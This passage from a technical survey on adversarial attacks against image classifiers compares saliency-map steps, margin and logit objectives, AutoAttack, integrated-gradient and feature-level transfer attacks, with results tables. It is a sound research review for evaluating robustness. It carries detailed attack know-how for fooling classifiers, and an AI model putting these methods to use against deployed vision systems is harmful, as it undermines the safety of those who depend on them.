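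The rival's logit can fall further than the true class's only if the absolute entries of the rival's gradient add up to more than those of the true class's gradient. In the shifted example, the sums are 6 for the rival and 3 for the true class.

### Subtracting the mean logit

We can remove the dependence on $g$ by subtracting the average of all $k$ logits before taking the gradient. A function added to every logit also adds itself to their average, so it cancels. The negative of the *centred* map is

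$$-\nabla_x\Big(z_y - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j z_j\Big) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\ne y}\big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

This direction is proportional to the plain average of the directions towards the wrong classes, and the averaging argument of Mangla and colleagues supports it, before they drop the wrong classes' gradients. In the two-class example, the centred map is $(-0.5, 1)$ both before and after the shift, and stepping against it gives FGSM's step. With more classes, centring and FGSM can give different steps, as in the three-class example, because centring gives a very unlikely wrong class as much weight as the most likely one.

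This direction is the same, up to a constant factor, as the one Wang and Wang call *mean contrast*. They compared it on nine ImageNet classifiers with the plain logit gradient, weighted contrast and *max contrast*, which subtracts only the highest rival's gradient. They moved all 50,000 validation images along the signs of each map to make the target class more likely, which is the attack in reverse. Weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy most. A larger rise in the logit did not guarantee a larger rise in either.

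Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the test in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* They learned from Wang and Wang that the original experiment had used $\epsilon = 0.003$, about three quarters of a grey level, not the printed 0.001. They also corrected errors in the printed update formula. As in the original experiment, steps along the weighted and max contrasts raised the probability and accuracy, while steps along the plain logit gradient and the mean contrast mainly raised the logit.

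Mean contrast thus behaved like the plain logit gradient, although only the logit gradient depends on $g$. Their Grad-CAM maps were also nearly identical on a dataset of 200 bird species. Eriksson and colleagues attribute this to the tiny factor that multiplies the other classes' maps, but that can't be the whole reason, because the average of 199 similar maps would be as strong as any one of them. Wang and Wang also point out that positive and negative contributions from different classes cancel. Centring is therefore a sound precaution against an altered network, but it probably does little to improve the attack on an ordinary one.

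### How ordinary training limits the problem

Lerma and Lucas warn that a harmful shift could arise by accident, because training does not penalise it. Their formula for the gradient of the loss gives some reason to doubt that this happens often. The derivative with respect to the logit is $p_y - 1$ for the true class and $p_j$ for each of the others, and these sum to zero. In the final layer, each class has its own weight vector, and all of these vectors multiply the same features. A step of plain gradient descent therefore changes the vectors by amounts that also sum to zero, so their average stays where it was at the start of training.

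With independent random starting weights, that average starts small, and the weight decay commonly used in training shrinks it further. The final layer therefore does not tend to build up a large shift common to all classes. This argument is not exact for optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately.

Even without a common shift, the logit map can mislead in an ordinary network when the true class shares features with its strongest rival. Wang and Wang give the example of an albatross photograph that a classifier labelled as a fulmar, with probabilities of 22% for albatross and 73% for fulmar. They blurred the areas that counted against albatross in the logit-based Grad-CAM map, which should have raised the albatross probability but lowered it to 1%. When they used the weighted contrast instead, the probability rose to 84%.

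That example was not typical. Wang and Wang repeated the blurring on bird photographs whose second most likely class had a probability above 10%, and measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. On average, the share rose from 0.29 to 0.41 with the logit map and to 0.78 with the weighted contrast. So the logit map usually pointed in a useful direction, but it was much less effective than the weighted contrast. Because the test blurred regions instead of taking sign steps, the figures are better evidence about the map than about the attack.

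Srinivas and Fleuret asked why logit gradients are interpretable in ordinary networks when they could be arbitrary. They noted that we can read a logit as the logarithm of a probability density, up to a constant. On this reading, $z_y$ measures how likely an image is as an example of class $y$. It can fall because the image looks less like that class or because it looks less like any natural image, and only the first helps an attacker. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that ordinary training happens to bring this implicit density close to the real distribution of images, which would explain the gradients' structure.

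To test the link, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on CIFAR-100 with an added term that either improved or worsened the match. The network with the worsened match had 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary network, but its maps were the noisiest of all the networks they compared. Its accuracy also fell the most when they deleted the pixels that each network's map ranked as least relevant. A modest difference in accuracy can thus accompany a large difference in the maps. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why the match should arise in ordinary training, so the good behaviour of logit gradients has been observed but is not guaranteed.

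### When softmax saturates

One clear advantage of the logit gradient is that it lacks the factor $1-p_y$, which shrinks the loss gradient towards zero as the classifier becomes certain. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so this shrinking would do no harm in exact arithmetic. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so the loss gradient eventually rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, and FGSM then returns the image unchanged.

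Defensive distillation, a method proposed to protect classifiers, produced this failure on a large scale. It trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network outputs. During training, both networks divide their logits by a *temperature*, such as 100, before applying softmax. In use, the second network skips the division, but it has learned to compensate by making its logits about 100 times larger, so it becomes extremely confident. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the ten logits on MNIST added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with it.

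Carlini and Wagner explained the consequences in a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). In most cases, the probabilities of the wrong classes were so small that they were rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, which made the gradients zero too. FGSM therefore failed, although adversarial examples still existed. Dividing the logits by the temperature again before softmax prevents this rounding, but FGSM still didn't work, and they could not explain why.

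Using logits was not enough either. An earlier attack by Papernot and colleagues selects pixels that raise the logit of a chosen wrong class and lower the sum of all the others. Its gradients do not vanish, yet it also failed against distillation. Carlini and Wagner traced this failure to how the attack weights every logit equally. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability near zero, but the attack counts it as much as a change of 10 in the highest logit. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes. The centred map also weights the wrong classes equally, so it may have the same weakness.

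Ordinary networks can saturate too. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) shows a standard ImageNet classifier labelling a photograph as an axolotl with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when it used the logit, but not when it used the probability. In another photograph, of a cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" wrongly highlighted the dog, while the probability map did not. As a compromise, Cai explains the sum of the logit and the log-probability. An attack on this sum would keep a usable gradient under saturation, but it would again depend on $g$, because the logit does.

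Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids both problems. It uses the difference between the target class's logit and the highest of the other logits. This difference does not pass through softmax, so it does not saturate, and any term common to all the logits cancels. With this objective, their attack succeeded on every image they tried against the distilled networks. An attacker who only wants an error can do the equivalent by lowering the margin.

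The margin, the loss and a single logit are all scalars, so the gradient of each takes one backward pass. Using a single logit's gradient therefore takes less computation than DeepFool's search, but no less than FGSM or a step against the margin's gradient.

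## How much accuracy does the attack cost?

Mangla and colleagues tested the negative-saliency step on ResNet-10, a small image classifier. For both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained one copy normally and another against five-step PGD. They attacked all four networks with a single step of 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. Accuracy fell every time, though they describe the drop only as "a reasonable extent".

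They give exact figures for a second test, on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, a deeper network of the same family. The table below compares their results for the saliency attack, five-step PGD and uniform noise, which changes each input value by a random amount up to $\epsilon$.

| Attack | $\epsilon$ | Accuracy, normal training (%) | Accuracy, PGD training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 8/255 | 62.21 | 50.96 |
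| Saliency attack | 4/255 | 13.03 | 44.03 |
| Saliency attack | 8/255 | 6.86 | 34.77 |
| Saliency attack | 16/255 | 3.92 | 21.04 |
| Five-step PGD | 2/255 | 7.76 | 40.13 |
| Five-step PGD | 3/255 | 3.35 | 35.41 |
| Five-step PGD | 4/255 | 1.94 | 31.01 |

The saliency attack is much stronger than noise. Noise at 32/255 left the normally trained network with 21.17% accuracy, while the saliency attack left it with less at only 4/255. But the attack is weak compared with PGD. At 8/255, it reduced the same network's accuracy about as much as PGD did at 2/255.

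The gap also depends on how the network was trained. Relative to accuracy under noise, the saliency attack at 4/255 caused a drop about four fifths as large as PGD's in the normally trained network, but only about a third as large in the PGD-trained one.

It is unclear which network produced the saliency maps for this second test. Mangla and colleagues describe it as an attack "using saliency maps generated by our method", and their training method takes its maps from a teacher, a separately trained network. If the attack also used the teacher's maps, it was a transfer attack, and a step against the target's own gradient might have reduced accuracy more. Networks trained with their method lost much less accuracy to this attack, but the attack closely resembles the perturbations those networks were trained on.

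### One step or one logit?

The negative-saliency step could be weaker than PGD because it takes only one step, or because it is designed to lower the true class's logit but not to raise a rival's. Mangla and colleagues do not report results for FGSM, which also takes one step, on the same networks. That comparison would have helped to separate the two causes.

Taking only one step weakens an attack even when it uses the loss gradient. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compared FGSM with 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A normally trained network had 26.41% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. A PGD-trained network had 56.88% under FGSM and 45.32% under PGD. These gaps are about as large as, or larger than, those between the saliency attack and PGD at 4/255, although the datasets and perturbation sizes differ.

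Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied the other possible cause in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*. They call lowering the true class's logit *suppression* and raising another class's logit *promotion*. They attacked ImageNet photographs to make a network predict a chosen wrong class, divided each perturbation into small squares, and removed one square at a time. They classed a square as mainly suppressing if removing it raised the true class's logit more than twice as much as it lowered the chosen class's logit, and as mainly promoting if removing it lowered the chosen class's logit more than twice as much as it raised the true class's logit. When the attack made the network classify a badger as a computer, most squares were mainly promoting.

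When Xu and colleagues confined the perturbation of a flatworm photograph to the region that mattered most for the correct label, the largest distortion needed to get it classified as a knot rose from 0.25 to 1.2. This is weak evidence about negative saliency because it comes from only one image, an attack aimed at a particular class has to raise that class's logit, and the restriction concerned where the perturbation could go, not which logit it targeted.

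A closer test comes from Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*. Their attack needs only an error, not a particular wrong class. It follows the gradient of a new loss, *relative cross-entropy*:

$$L_{\text{rel}}(x,y) = L(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} L(x,j), \qquad \nabla_x L_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y$$

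This gradient is the negative of the centred map, so each step favours no particular rival. In ordinary networks, it is very close to the negative of the plain saliency map. Zhang and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's thousand logits summed to 0.01 on average, while their absolute values summed to about 1,830. The sum of the logits hardly varied between images, so its gradient should be close to zero, and subtracting the mean logit should barely change the map. This may explain why mean contrast behaved like the plain logit gradient when Eriksson and colleagues repeated Wang and Wang's experiment.

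With 20 steps at 16/255, the relative cross-entropy attack fooled a normally trained ResNet-50 on all 1,000 test images. Attacks on the usual loss and on the margin did too, and all three still succeeded on every image at 4/255. At 16/255, relative cross-entropy pushed the true class to last place of the 1,000 classes on every image, while the usual loss pushed it to 753rd on average and the margin to 391st. In the first few steps, the usual loss fooled the network more often than relative cross-entropy did, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their attack ignoring which decision boundary is close. Suppressing the true class is therefore enough to fool an ordinary network on every image, but it takes more than one step to do so reliably.

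Ma and colleagues directly tested an iterated attack on the true logit against five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. They used 20-step PGD at 8/255 to attack the usual loss, the margin, the true class's logit alone, or the highest rival's logit alone. On the network with standard PGD training, lowering only the true logit worked less well than attacking the margin. On the other four, which used variants of adversarial training, lowering only the true logit worked about as well as attacking the usual loss, but raising only the rival's logit worked better than either.

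Ma and colleagues explain this with what they call *imbalanced gradients*. Lowering the true class's logit and raising the rival's require opposite changes to some input values, and the larger gradient determines which way a margin attack moves them. In these four networks, the true class's gradient was larger and sent the attack in a poor direction. For an example image on one network, moving in the negative-saliency direction left the margin almost unchanged, while moving in the opposite direction led to a misclassification.

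One cause of the imbalance is label smoothing, which trains the network to give every wrong class a small, equal probability instead of zero. Ma and colleagues argue that this shrinks the gradients of the rival classes' logits. When they added it to ordinary training, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 10.86%, but a stronger attack still reduced it to zero.

Taking only one step is therefore probably the main weakness of negative saliency against normally trained networks. Against networks with standard PGD training, ignoring the rival classes also seems to weaken the attack. This fits the results of Mangla and colleagues, where negative saliency caused a smaller fraction of PGD's accuracy loss, although a transfer attack could have produced the same pattern.

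### What surviving a weak attack proves

A network's *worst-case accuracy* at a given $\epsilon$ is the share of images that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. An attack tries only some of those perturbations. Each error it finds proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack does not prove that an image is safe. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. For two attacks $A$ and $B$,

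$$\text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under both} \;\le\; \min(\text{accuracy under } A,\ \text{accuracy under } B)$$

where "accuracy under both" counts an image only if the network withstands each attack on it. In the CIFAR-100 test, the saliency attack shows that the PGD-trained network's worst-case accuracy at 4/255 is at most 44.03%. Mangla and colleagues also ran 40-step PGD, which lowers that bound to 30.65%. Someone who used only the saliency attack would have overestimated the network's robustness by at least 13 percentage points.

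The overestimate can be much larger if researchers design a defence around a weak attack. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) that a model may then improve against that attack without improving in the worst case. They built attacks from gradient-free optimisation methods and reduced the accuracy of several then-recent defences to near zero.

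### AutoAttack and current practice

Researchers now usually evaluate defences with a set of strong attacks. The standard set is AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of $2\epsilon$, halve the step size when progress stalls, and continue from the best image found so far. One follows the usual loss. The other follows the *difference of logits ratio*, which for a correctly classified image is

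$$-\frac{z_y - z_{(2)}}{z_y - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the second- and third-highest logits. Adding the same function to every logit leaves this ratio unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a positive constant. The objective therefore avoids both the arbitrary shifts that affect saliency maps and the saturation that affects the loss gradient. On one CIFAR-10 network whose loss gradient had rounded to zero almost everywhere, the loss-based attack left 79.67% accuracy, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. The attack on the ratio left 41.16%.

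AutoAttack aims this second PGD attack at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, using a version of the ratio for a chosen class. Croce and Hein compared this targeted attack with one that could end in any wrong class. The targeted attack gave lower accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.5 points. Negative saliency doesn't target particular wrong classes, so it lacks this advantage.

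Of the remaining two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a decision boundary, much as DeepFool does, and also targets nine classes in turn. The other, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the network's output scores, so misleading gradients cannot affect it.

Combining attacks lowers accuracy further because they succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.64%, 35.93%, 35.41% and 61.30% under AutoAttack's four attacks separately, and 34.22% under all four together. The network's developers had reported 57.23%. Across 49 networks from published defences, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13. One network had 89.48% accuracy under the loss-based attack and 0% under the full set.

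AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a lower bound requires a mathematical proof. Croce and Hein discuss an MNIST network for which AutoAttack left 93.96% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.3$ and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. The gap is unknown for most networks, but some evidence suggests that AutoAttack is hard to improve on. Ma and colleagues replaced two of its four attacks with their own and tested 17 CIFAR-10 defences, and the result never changed by more than 0.4 points.

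Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence. Because its settings are fixed, it cannot adapt to an unusual defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues treat *adaptive attacks*, which are designed against a particular defence, as the real test, and note that few defences have withstood them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, allows for such attacks by listing both a defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has achieved (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

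Running the full set of attacks often takes longer than training the network, according to Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. A single attack is faster, but the choice of objective then matters more. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin was the most reliable objective on average but sometimes did worse than the usual loss. Using both in the same PGD run lowered accuracy by about another percentage point on average.

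Some of these stronger single attacks include an early suppression stage. The attack of Ma and colleagues runs for 100 steps from each random starting point. For the first 20 steps, it only lowers the true class's logit or only raises the highest rival's, alternating from one start to the next. It then attacks the margin for the remaining 80. Xie and colleagues kept this design but replaced logits with probabilities, and their version outperformed earlier single attacks on leading RobustBench models. Because it uses probabilities, its suppression stage follows the loss gradient instead of the saliency map.

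## How have explanations been used to build stronger attacks?

Attackers have used explanation methods to choose which pixels to change and, more recently, to find perturbations that carry over to other models. Most of the work concerns transfer attacks. PGD already fools nearly every undefended network whose gradients the attacker can compute, so a better direction adds little. When the target is hidden, the attacker relies on a surrogate model, whose gradient is an unreliable guide to the target. Attributions might point to something that different networks share.

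### Choosing which pixels to change

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the *Jacobian-based saliency map attack*. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class's output with respect to every pixel. The attack aims for a chosen wrong class $t$ and tries to change as few pixels as possible, but it turns each pixel it changes fully white. It scores pixel $i$ by

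$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \partial_i z_t < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \sum_{j\ne t}\partial_i z_j > 0 \\[4pt] \partial_i z_t \,\Big|\sum_{j\ne t}\partial_i z_j\Big| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pixel gets a positive score only if brightening it raises the logit of class $t$ and lowers the sum of the other logits. Very few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs of pixels by adding their derivatives. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the sum of the others, and a second pixel has −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions, but their summed derivatives, 4.5 and −5.9, do. The attack whitens the best pair, recomputes the derivatives, and repeats until the label changes or it reaches a limit on the number of pixels.

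The attack reached the chosen class in 97.10% of 270,000 runs on LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, with changes limited to 14.5% of the pixels. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. A version that blackens pixels instead of whitening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time. The changes are visible, but volunteers still correctly named about 90% of digits with fewer than 14.29% of their pixels changed, compared with 95.3% of the original digits.

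The negative-saliency step changes every pixel a little and ignores the sizes of the gradient entries, whereas this attack uses those sizes to pick two pixels and changes them as much as possible. This attack also takes account of the wrong classes, which the negative-saliency step leaves out.

Papernot and colleagues computed the derivatives from logits because softmax made them extreme. This choice also changes the scoring rule. Probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives with respect to any pixel add up to zero. If the map used probabilities, the two tests would be the same, and the score would be the square of the target class's derivative. With logits the tests are separate, but adding the same function to every logit changes the map, as it also does for the map behind the negative-saliency step.

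Scoring pairs is feasible for small images. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, while a 224 by 224 colour photograph has about 11 billion pairs of input values. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists the computation needed for ImageNet-sized images as an important limitation of the attack.

### Integrated gradients

Later attacks replaced the plain gradient with *integrated gradients*, an attribution method designed to correct a weakness of gradient maps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and illustrated the weakness with a one-input network that computes $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no importance, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

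Integrated gradients compare the image $x$ with a *baseline* $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, usually a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image and multiplies it by the difference between the two:

$$\text{IG}_k(x) = (x_k - x'_k)\int_0^1 \partial_k F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The attributions of all the inputs always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called *completeness*. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path approximates the integral.

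Many other paths lead from the baseline to the image, and each gives a different attribution that is also complete. Sundararajan and colleagues used a list of axioms to argue that the straight line is the natural choice. Researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave four sets of axioms that single out the straight-line method within a class of attribution methods.

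None of these axioms is about attacks, and satisfying them does not necessarily make integrated gradients a better attack direction. At $x=2$ the attribution is positive, so an attacker who steps against it lowers $x$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, $x can fall only to 1.5, where the output is still 1. The step fails because the attribution covers the whole path from the baseline, while the attacker can move only a short way from the image. The same step would work on a network whose output levels off at 1.8 instead of 1, since lowering $x$ from 2 to 1.5 reduces that output, even though the gradient at $x=2$ is zero there too.

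### Stepping against an attribution

Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, put integrated gradients in the place of the saliency map. Their attack, TAIG, takes $F$ to be the true class's logit and a black image as the baseline:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\text{IG}(x)\big)$$

TAIG usually repeats this step many times within the limit $\epsilon$. No pixel is darker than black, so the factor $x_k - x'_k$ is never negative and cannot change a sign. TAIG therefore steps against the average of the logit's gradients over progressively darker copies of the image. It never changes a pure black pixel, because the factor there is zero at every step. In a ReLU network without bias terms, darkening the whole image would not change the gradient, so TAIG would move every non-black pixel exactly as the negative-saliency step does. Real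 networks have biases, so the gradients on darker copies differ from the gradient on the original image.

Huang and Kong also tried a path that zigzags from black to the image through several turning points, with random noise of up to $\epsilon$ in each pixel. With this path, the attack averages over copies of the image that are darker and noisier. They call the straight-path version TAIG-S and the random-path version TAIG-R.

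They argue that the signs of the integrated gradients approximate the signs of the plain gradient. Their argument starts from the claim that a pixel's attribution in a ReLU network depends only on that pixel, because the network's second derivatives are zero. This is not true in general. For the function $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ with a black baseline, the attribution of $a$ is 0.5 when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, but 0.67 when $b$ is 2. The second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, but the gradient jumps where the ReLU switches on, and changing $b$ moves that point along the path.

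Next, they estimate how each attribution changes with its pixel's value, using the difference between the current attribution and a target of zero. If they assume that the attribution reaches zero at a lower pixel value, the estimate has the same sign as the attribution. They note in an appendix that assuming a higher value flips the sign, so the attack would raise the logit. They defend their choice on the grounds that the last part of the path lies close to the image, so the gradients there resemble the gradient at the image. This is a better argument than the derivation, but it gives no reason to expect the average over the whole path to match that gradient closely.

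The match is weak. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the signs agreed with the plain gradient's for an average of 68% of input values with the straight path and 58% with the random path, compared with 50% expected by chance. If disagreements were as common among large gradient entries as among small ones, a TAIG step would, to first order, lower the logit by only 36% as much as a negative-saliency step with the straight path and 16% as much with the random path.

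The straight path gave the weaker of the two attacks in Huang and Kong's results, though it should have given the stronger one if TAIG worked because it approximates the gradient. They made perturbations on the ResNet-50 with $\epsilon = 0.03$, or nearly eight grey levels, and tested them on five other ImageNet networks. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified.

| Path | Signs matching the gradient | One step, surrogate | One step, other networks | 20 steps, other networks |
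|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 68 | 84.00 | 27.17 | 31.72 |
| Random | 58 | 92.92 | 36.03 | 52.82 |

With 20 steps, both versions fooled the surrogate on every image. Huang and Kong comment that matching the gradient more closely would strengthen only white-box attacks. Their one-step results contradict this, because the random path also did better on the surrogate. This is probably because the gradient at the image is accurate only over a tiny distance, as Szymkowiak and colleagues showed. Averaging over noisy copies gives a direction that stays accurate over more of the step.

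To test whether attributions are better than gradients, Huang and Kong also replaced gradients with attributions in three existing transfer attacks. With the random path and $\epsilon = 0.03$, the attacks' average success rates rose from 45.04% to 61.00%, from 42.74% to 67.46%, and from 27.78% to 63.39%. The straight path gave smaller gains. The attacks ran for the same number of steps as before, but each step needed about 30 gradients instead of one. The substitution also replaced the loss with the true class's logit, so it changed several things at once.

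A fairer test gave every attack 600 gradients per image. TAIG-R averaged 52.82%, ahead of LinBP at 46.45%, which ignores some of the network's non-linear functions when it computes gradients. TAIG-S averaged 31.72%, slightly ahead of the 27.76% for an attack that averages loss gradients over darkened copies of the image and isn't based on attribution theory. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, TAIG-R's lead over LinBP shrank to 0.1 percentage points.

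### When the baseline reverses the step

TAIG's direction depends on a black baseline. Wherever the baseline is brighter than the image, the factor $x_k - x'_k$ is negative and reverses the sign of the gradient. In the earlier two-pixel example, where the logit is $2a - 3b$, suppose both pixels are 0.5 and the attacker moves each one by 0.1 against its attribution.

| Baseline $(a, b)$ | Attributions | Step | Change in logit |
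|---|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | (1.0, −1.5) | lower $a$, raise $b$ | −0.5 |
| White, (1, 1) | (−1.0, 1.5) | raise $a$, lower $b$ | +0.5 |
| Mixed, (0.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.9) | lower both | +0.1 |

All three attributions are correct as explanations. The grey value of $b$ supports the class compared with a white image, because a brighter $b$ counts against the class and grey is darker than white. To lower the logit, the attacker must brighten $b$ towards the white baseline, but subtracting the sign of its attribution darkens it.

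*Momentum integrated gradients* (MIG), a 2023 attack, follows a running total of the integrated gradients from all its steps so far, which steadies its direction. In *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to steady it further by averaging over several baselines. With six arbitrary baselines, such as noise images, the attack's success rate instead fell from 100% to 18.6% on the surrogate, a ResNet-18, and from 50.8% to 13.6% on average across seven other networks and five defences.

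To fix this, they use only *monotonic* paths, on which no pixel gets darker on the way from the baseline to the image. To make suitable baselines, they sort the pixel values in each colour channel, cut the sorted list at random places, and replace every value in each section with the section's lowest value. This produces a coarser copy of the image in which no pixel is brighter than in the original.

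They also found that gradients at neighbouring points on a path are nearly parallel, so adding more points brings little new information. They therefore included randomly resized, padded or warped copies of the image, and discarded any paths from those copies that were not monotonic. The full attack, MuMoDIG, combines all of these changes.

| Version of the attack | Mean success on other models (%) |
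|---|---|
| MIG, black baseline | 50.8 |
| Six arbitrary baselines | 13.6 |
| One monotonic baseline | 53.0 |
| Six monotonic baselines | 56.4 |
| Transformed copies added, all paths kept | 61.6 |
| Transformed copies added, only monotonic paths kept (MuMoDIG) | 73.9 |

Better baselines added 5.6 points, and using transformed copies of the image with the monotonic filter added another 17.5. Much of the improvement comes from varying the image, which many transfer attacks do without attributions.

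Ren and colleagues state as a general rule that the path should be monotonic, but TAIG-R's results suggest that this is too strict. With 30 segments, its path brightens a mid-grey pixel by about 0.017 per segment, while the noise at $\epsilon = 0.03$ moves the pixel by up to 0.03 in either direction at each turning point. If every turning point has fresh noise, the pixel gets darker on about a quarter of the segments. Even so, TAIG-R transfers much better than the straight, monotonic path. A backward segment probably does little harm if the next one offsets it. With an arbitrary baseline, the path as a whole runs backwards for many pixels, and no later segment offsets this.

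An attacker could also avoid the problem by averaging the gradients without multiplying by $x_k - x'_k$. The attributions would then no longer add up to the score, as completeness requires, but this doesn't matter for an attack that uses only their signs.

Ren and colleagues define these attacks with the class's softmax probability instead of its logit. For a single image, the probability and its logarithm both give FGSM's step, but averaging their gradients along a path can give different steps. The probability's gradient is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by the probability, so copies to which the network gives a low probability for the class count for less. Ren and colleagues found that the logarithm worked slightly better for both MuMoDIG and earlier attacks of this type. With the logarithm, these attacks average the loss gradients that FGSM follows, and the arbitrariness of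 the logit map no longer affects them.

### Attacking features inside the network

Different networks might have features in common, such as a response to a dog's ears, but these are far removed from individual pixels. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) therefore targets an inner layer. Its attack, FIA, estimates how much each feature in that layer supports the true class, then changes the image to weaken the most important features.

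An ordinary gradient at an inner layer is noisy, with large values away from the object. FIA makes $N$ copies of the image, sets random pixels in each to zero, and averages the gradients of the true class's logit with respect to the layer's features $f$:

$$w = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial f}\bigg|_{x\odot M_n}$$

Here $M_n$ is the $n$-th random mask of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $C$ scales the result to length 1. Wang and colleagues reason that masking disturbs details that only this network responds to, which then average out, while the object's overall shape survives. FIA computes the weights once, from the original image, and then uses momentum sign steps to minimise

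$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \sum_k w_k\, f_k(x')$$

Lowering this sum weakens features with positive weights and strengthens those with negative weights. FIA is closely related to negative saliency. Without masks, the weights are the logit's gradient at the inner layer. If the network's whole computation also passes through that layer, the chain rule makes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ at the original image proportional to the saliency map, so FIA's first step is a negative-saliency step. Later steps differ because FIA recomputes how the pixels affect the features but not how the features affect the logit. It therefore treats the layers above the inner layer as linear, which may stop it from exploiting their peculiarities.

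Wang and colleagues made perturbations on Inception-v3 and tested them on a ResNet-50. Those made with FIA fooled the ResNet-50 on 70.4% of images, compared with 33.1% for momentum FGSM, which repeats FGSM with a running total of past gradients. An attack that distorts the inner features as much as possible, regardless of their importance, reached 42.6%. This suggests that weighting the features by importance helps, in addition to attacking an inner layer.

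The *neuron attribution-based attack* (NAA) replaces FIA's masked average with a path integral, as in integrated gradients. It computes each inner neuron's contribution to the output along the path, then lowers the weighted sum of those contributions.

### How the attacks compare

Each of these papers reports gains over earlier attacks, but they use different surrogates, targets, numbers of steps and amounts of computation. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), a different group from FIA's inventors, ran over a hundred transfer attacks in a common framework for *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They generated most of the perturbations on a ResNet-50, using 1,000 images, $\epsilon = 16/255$ and ten steps. They then tested the perturbations on eight ordinary networks, including the surrogate, and five defences.

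| Attack | Source of the direction | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TAIG | integrated gradients | 31.1 |
| Momentum FGSM | loss gradient | 38.3 |
| FIA | masked gradients at an inner layer | 38.6 |
| NAA | path integral at an inner layer | 40.5 |
| MIG | integrated gradients with momentum | 47.9 |
| SIM | loss gradients on darkened copies, with momentum | 47.9 |
| MuMoDIG | several monotonic paths and transformed copies | 65.2 |
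| GRA | loss gradients at random nearby points | 67.9 |
| BFA | improved weights at an inner layer | 71.6 |
| MEF | loss gradients in flat regions of the loss | 77.5 |

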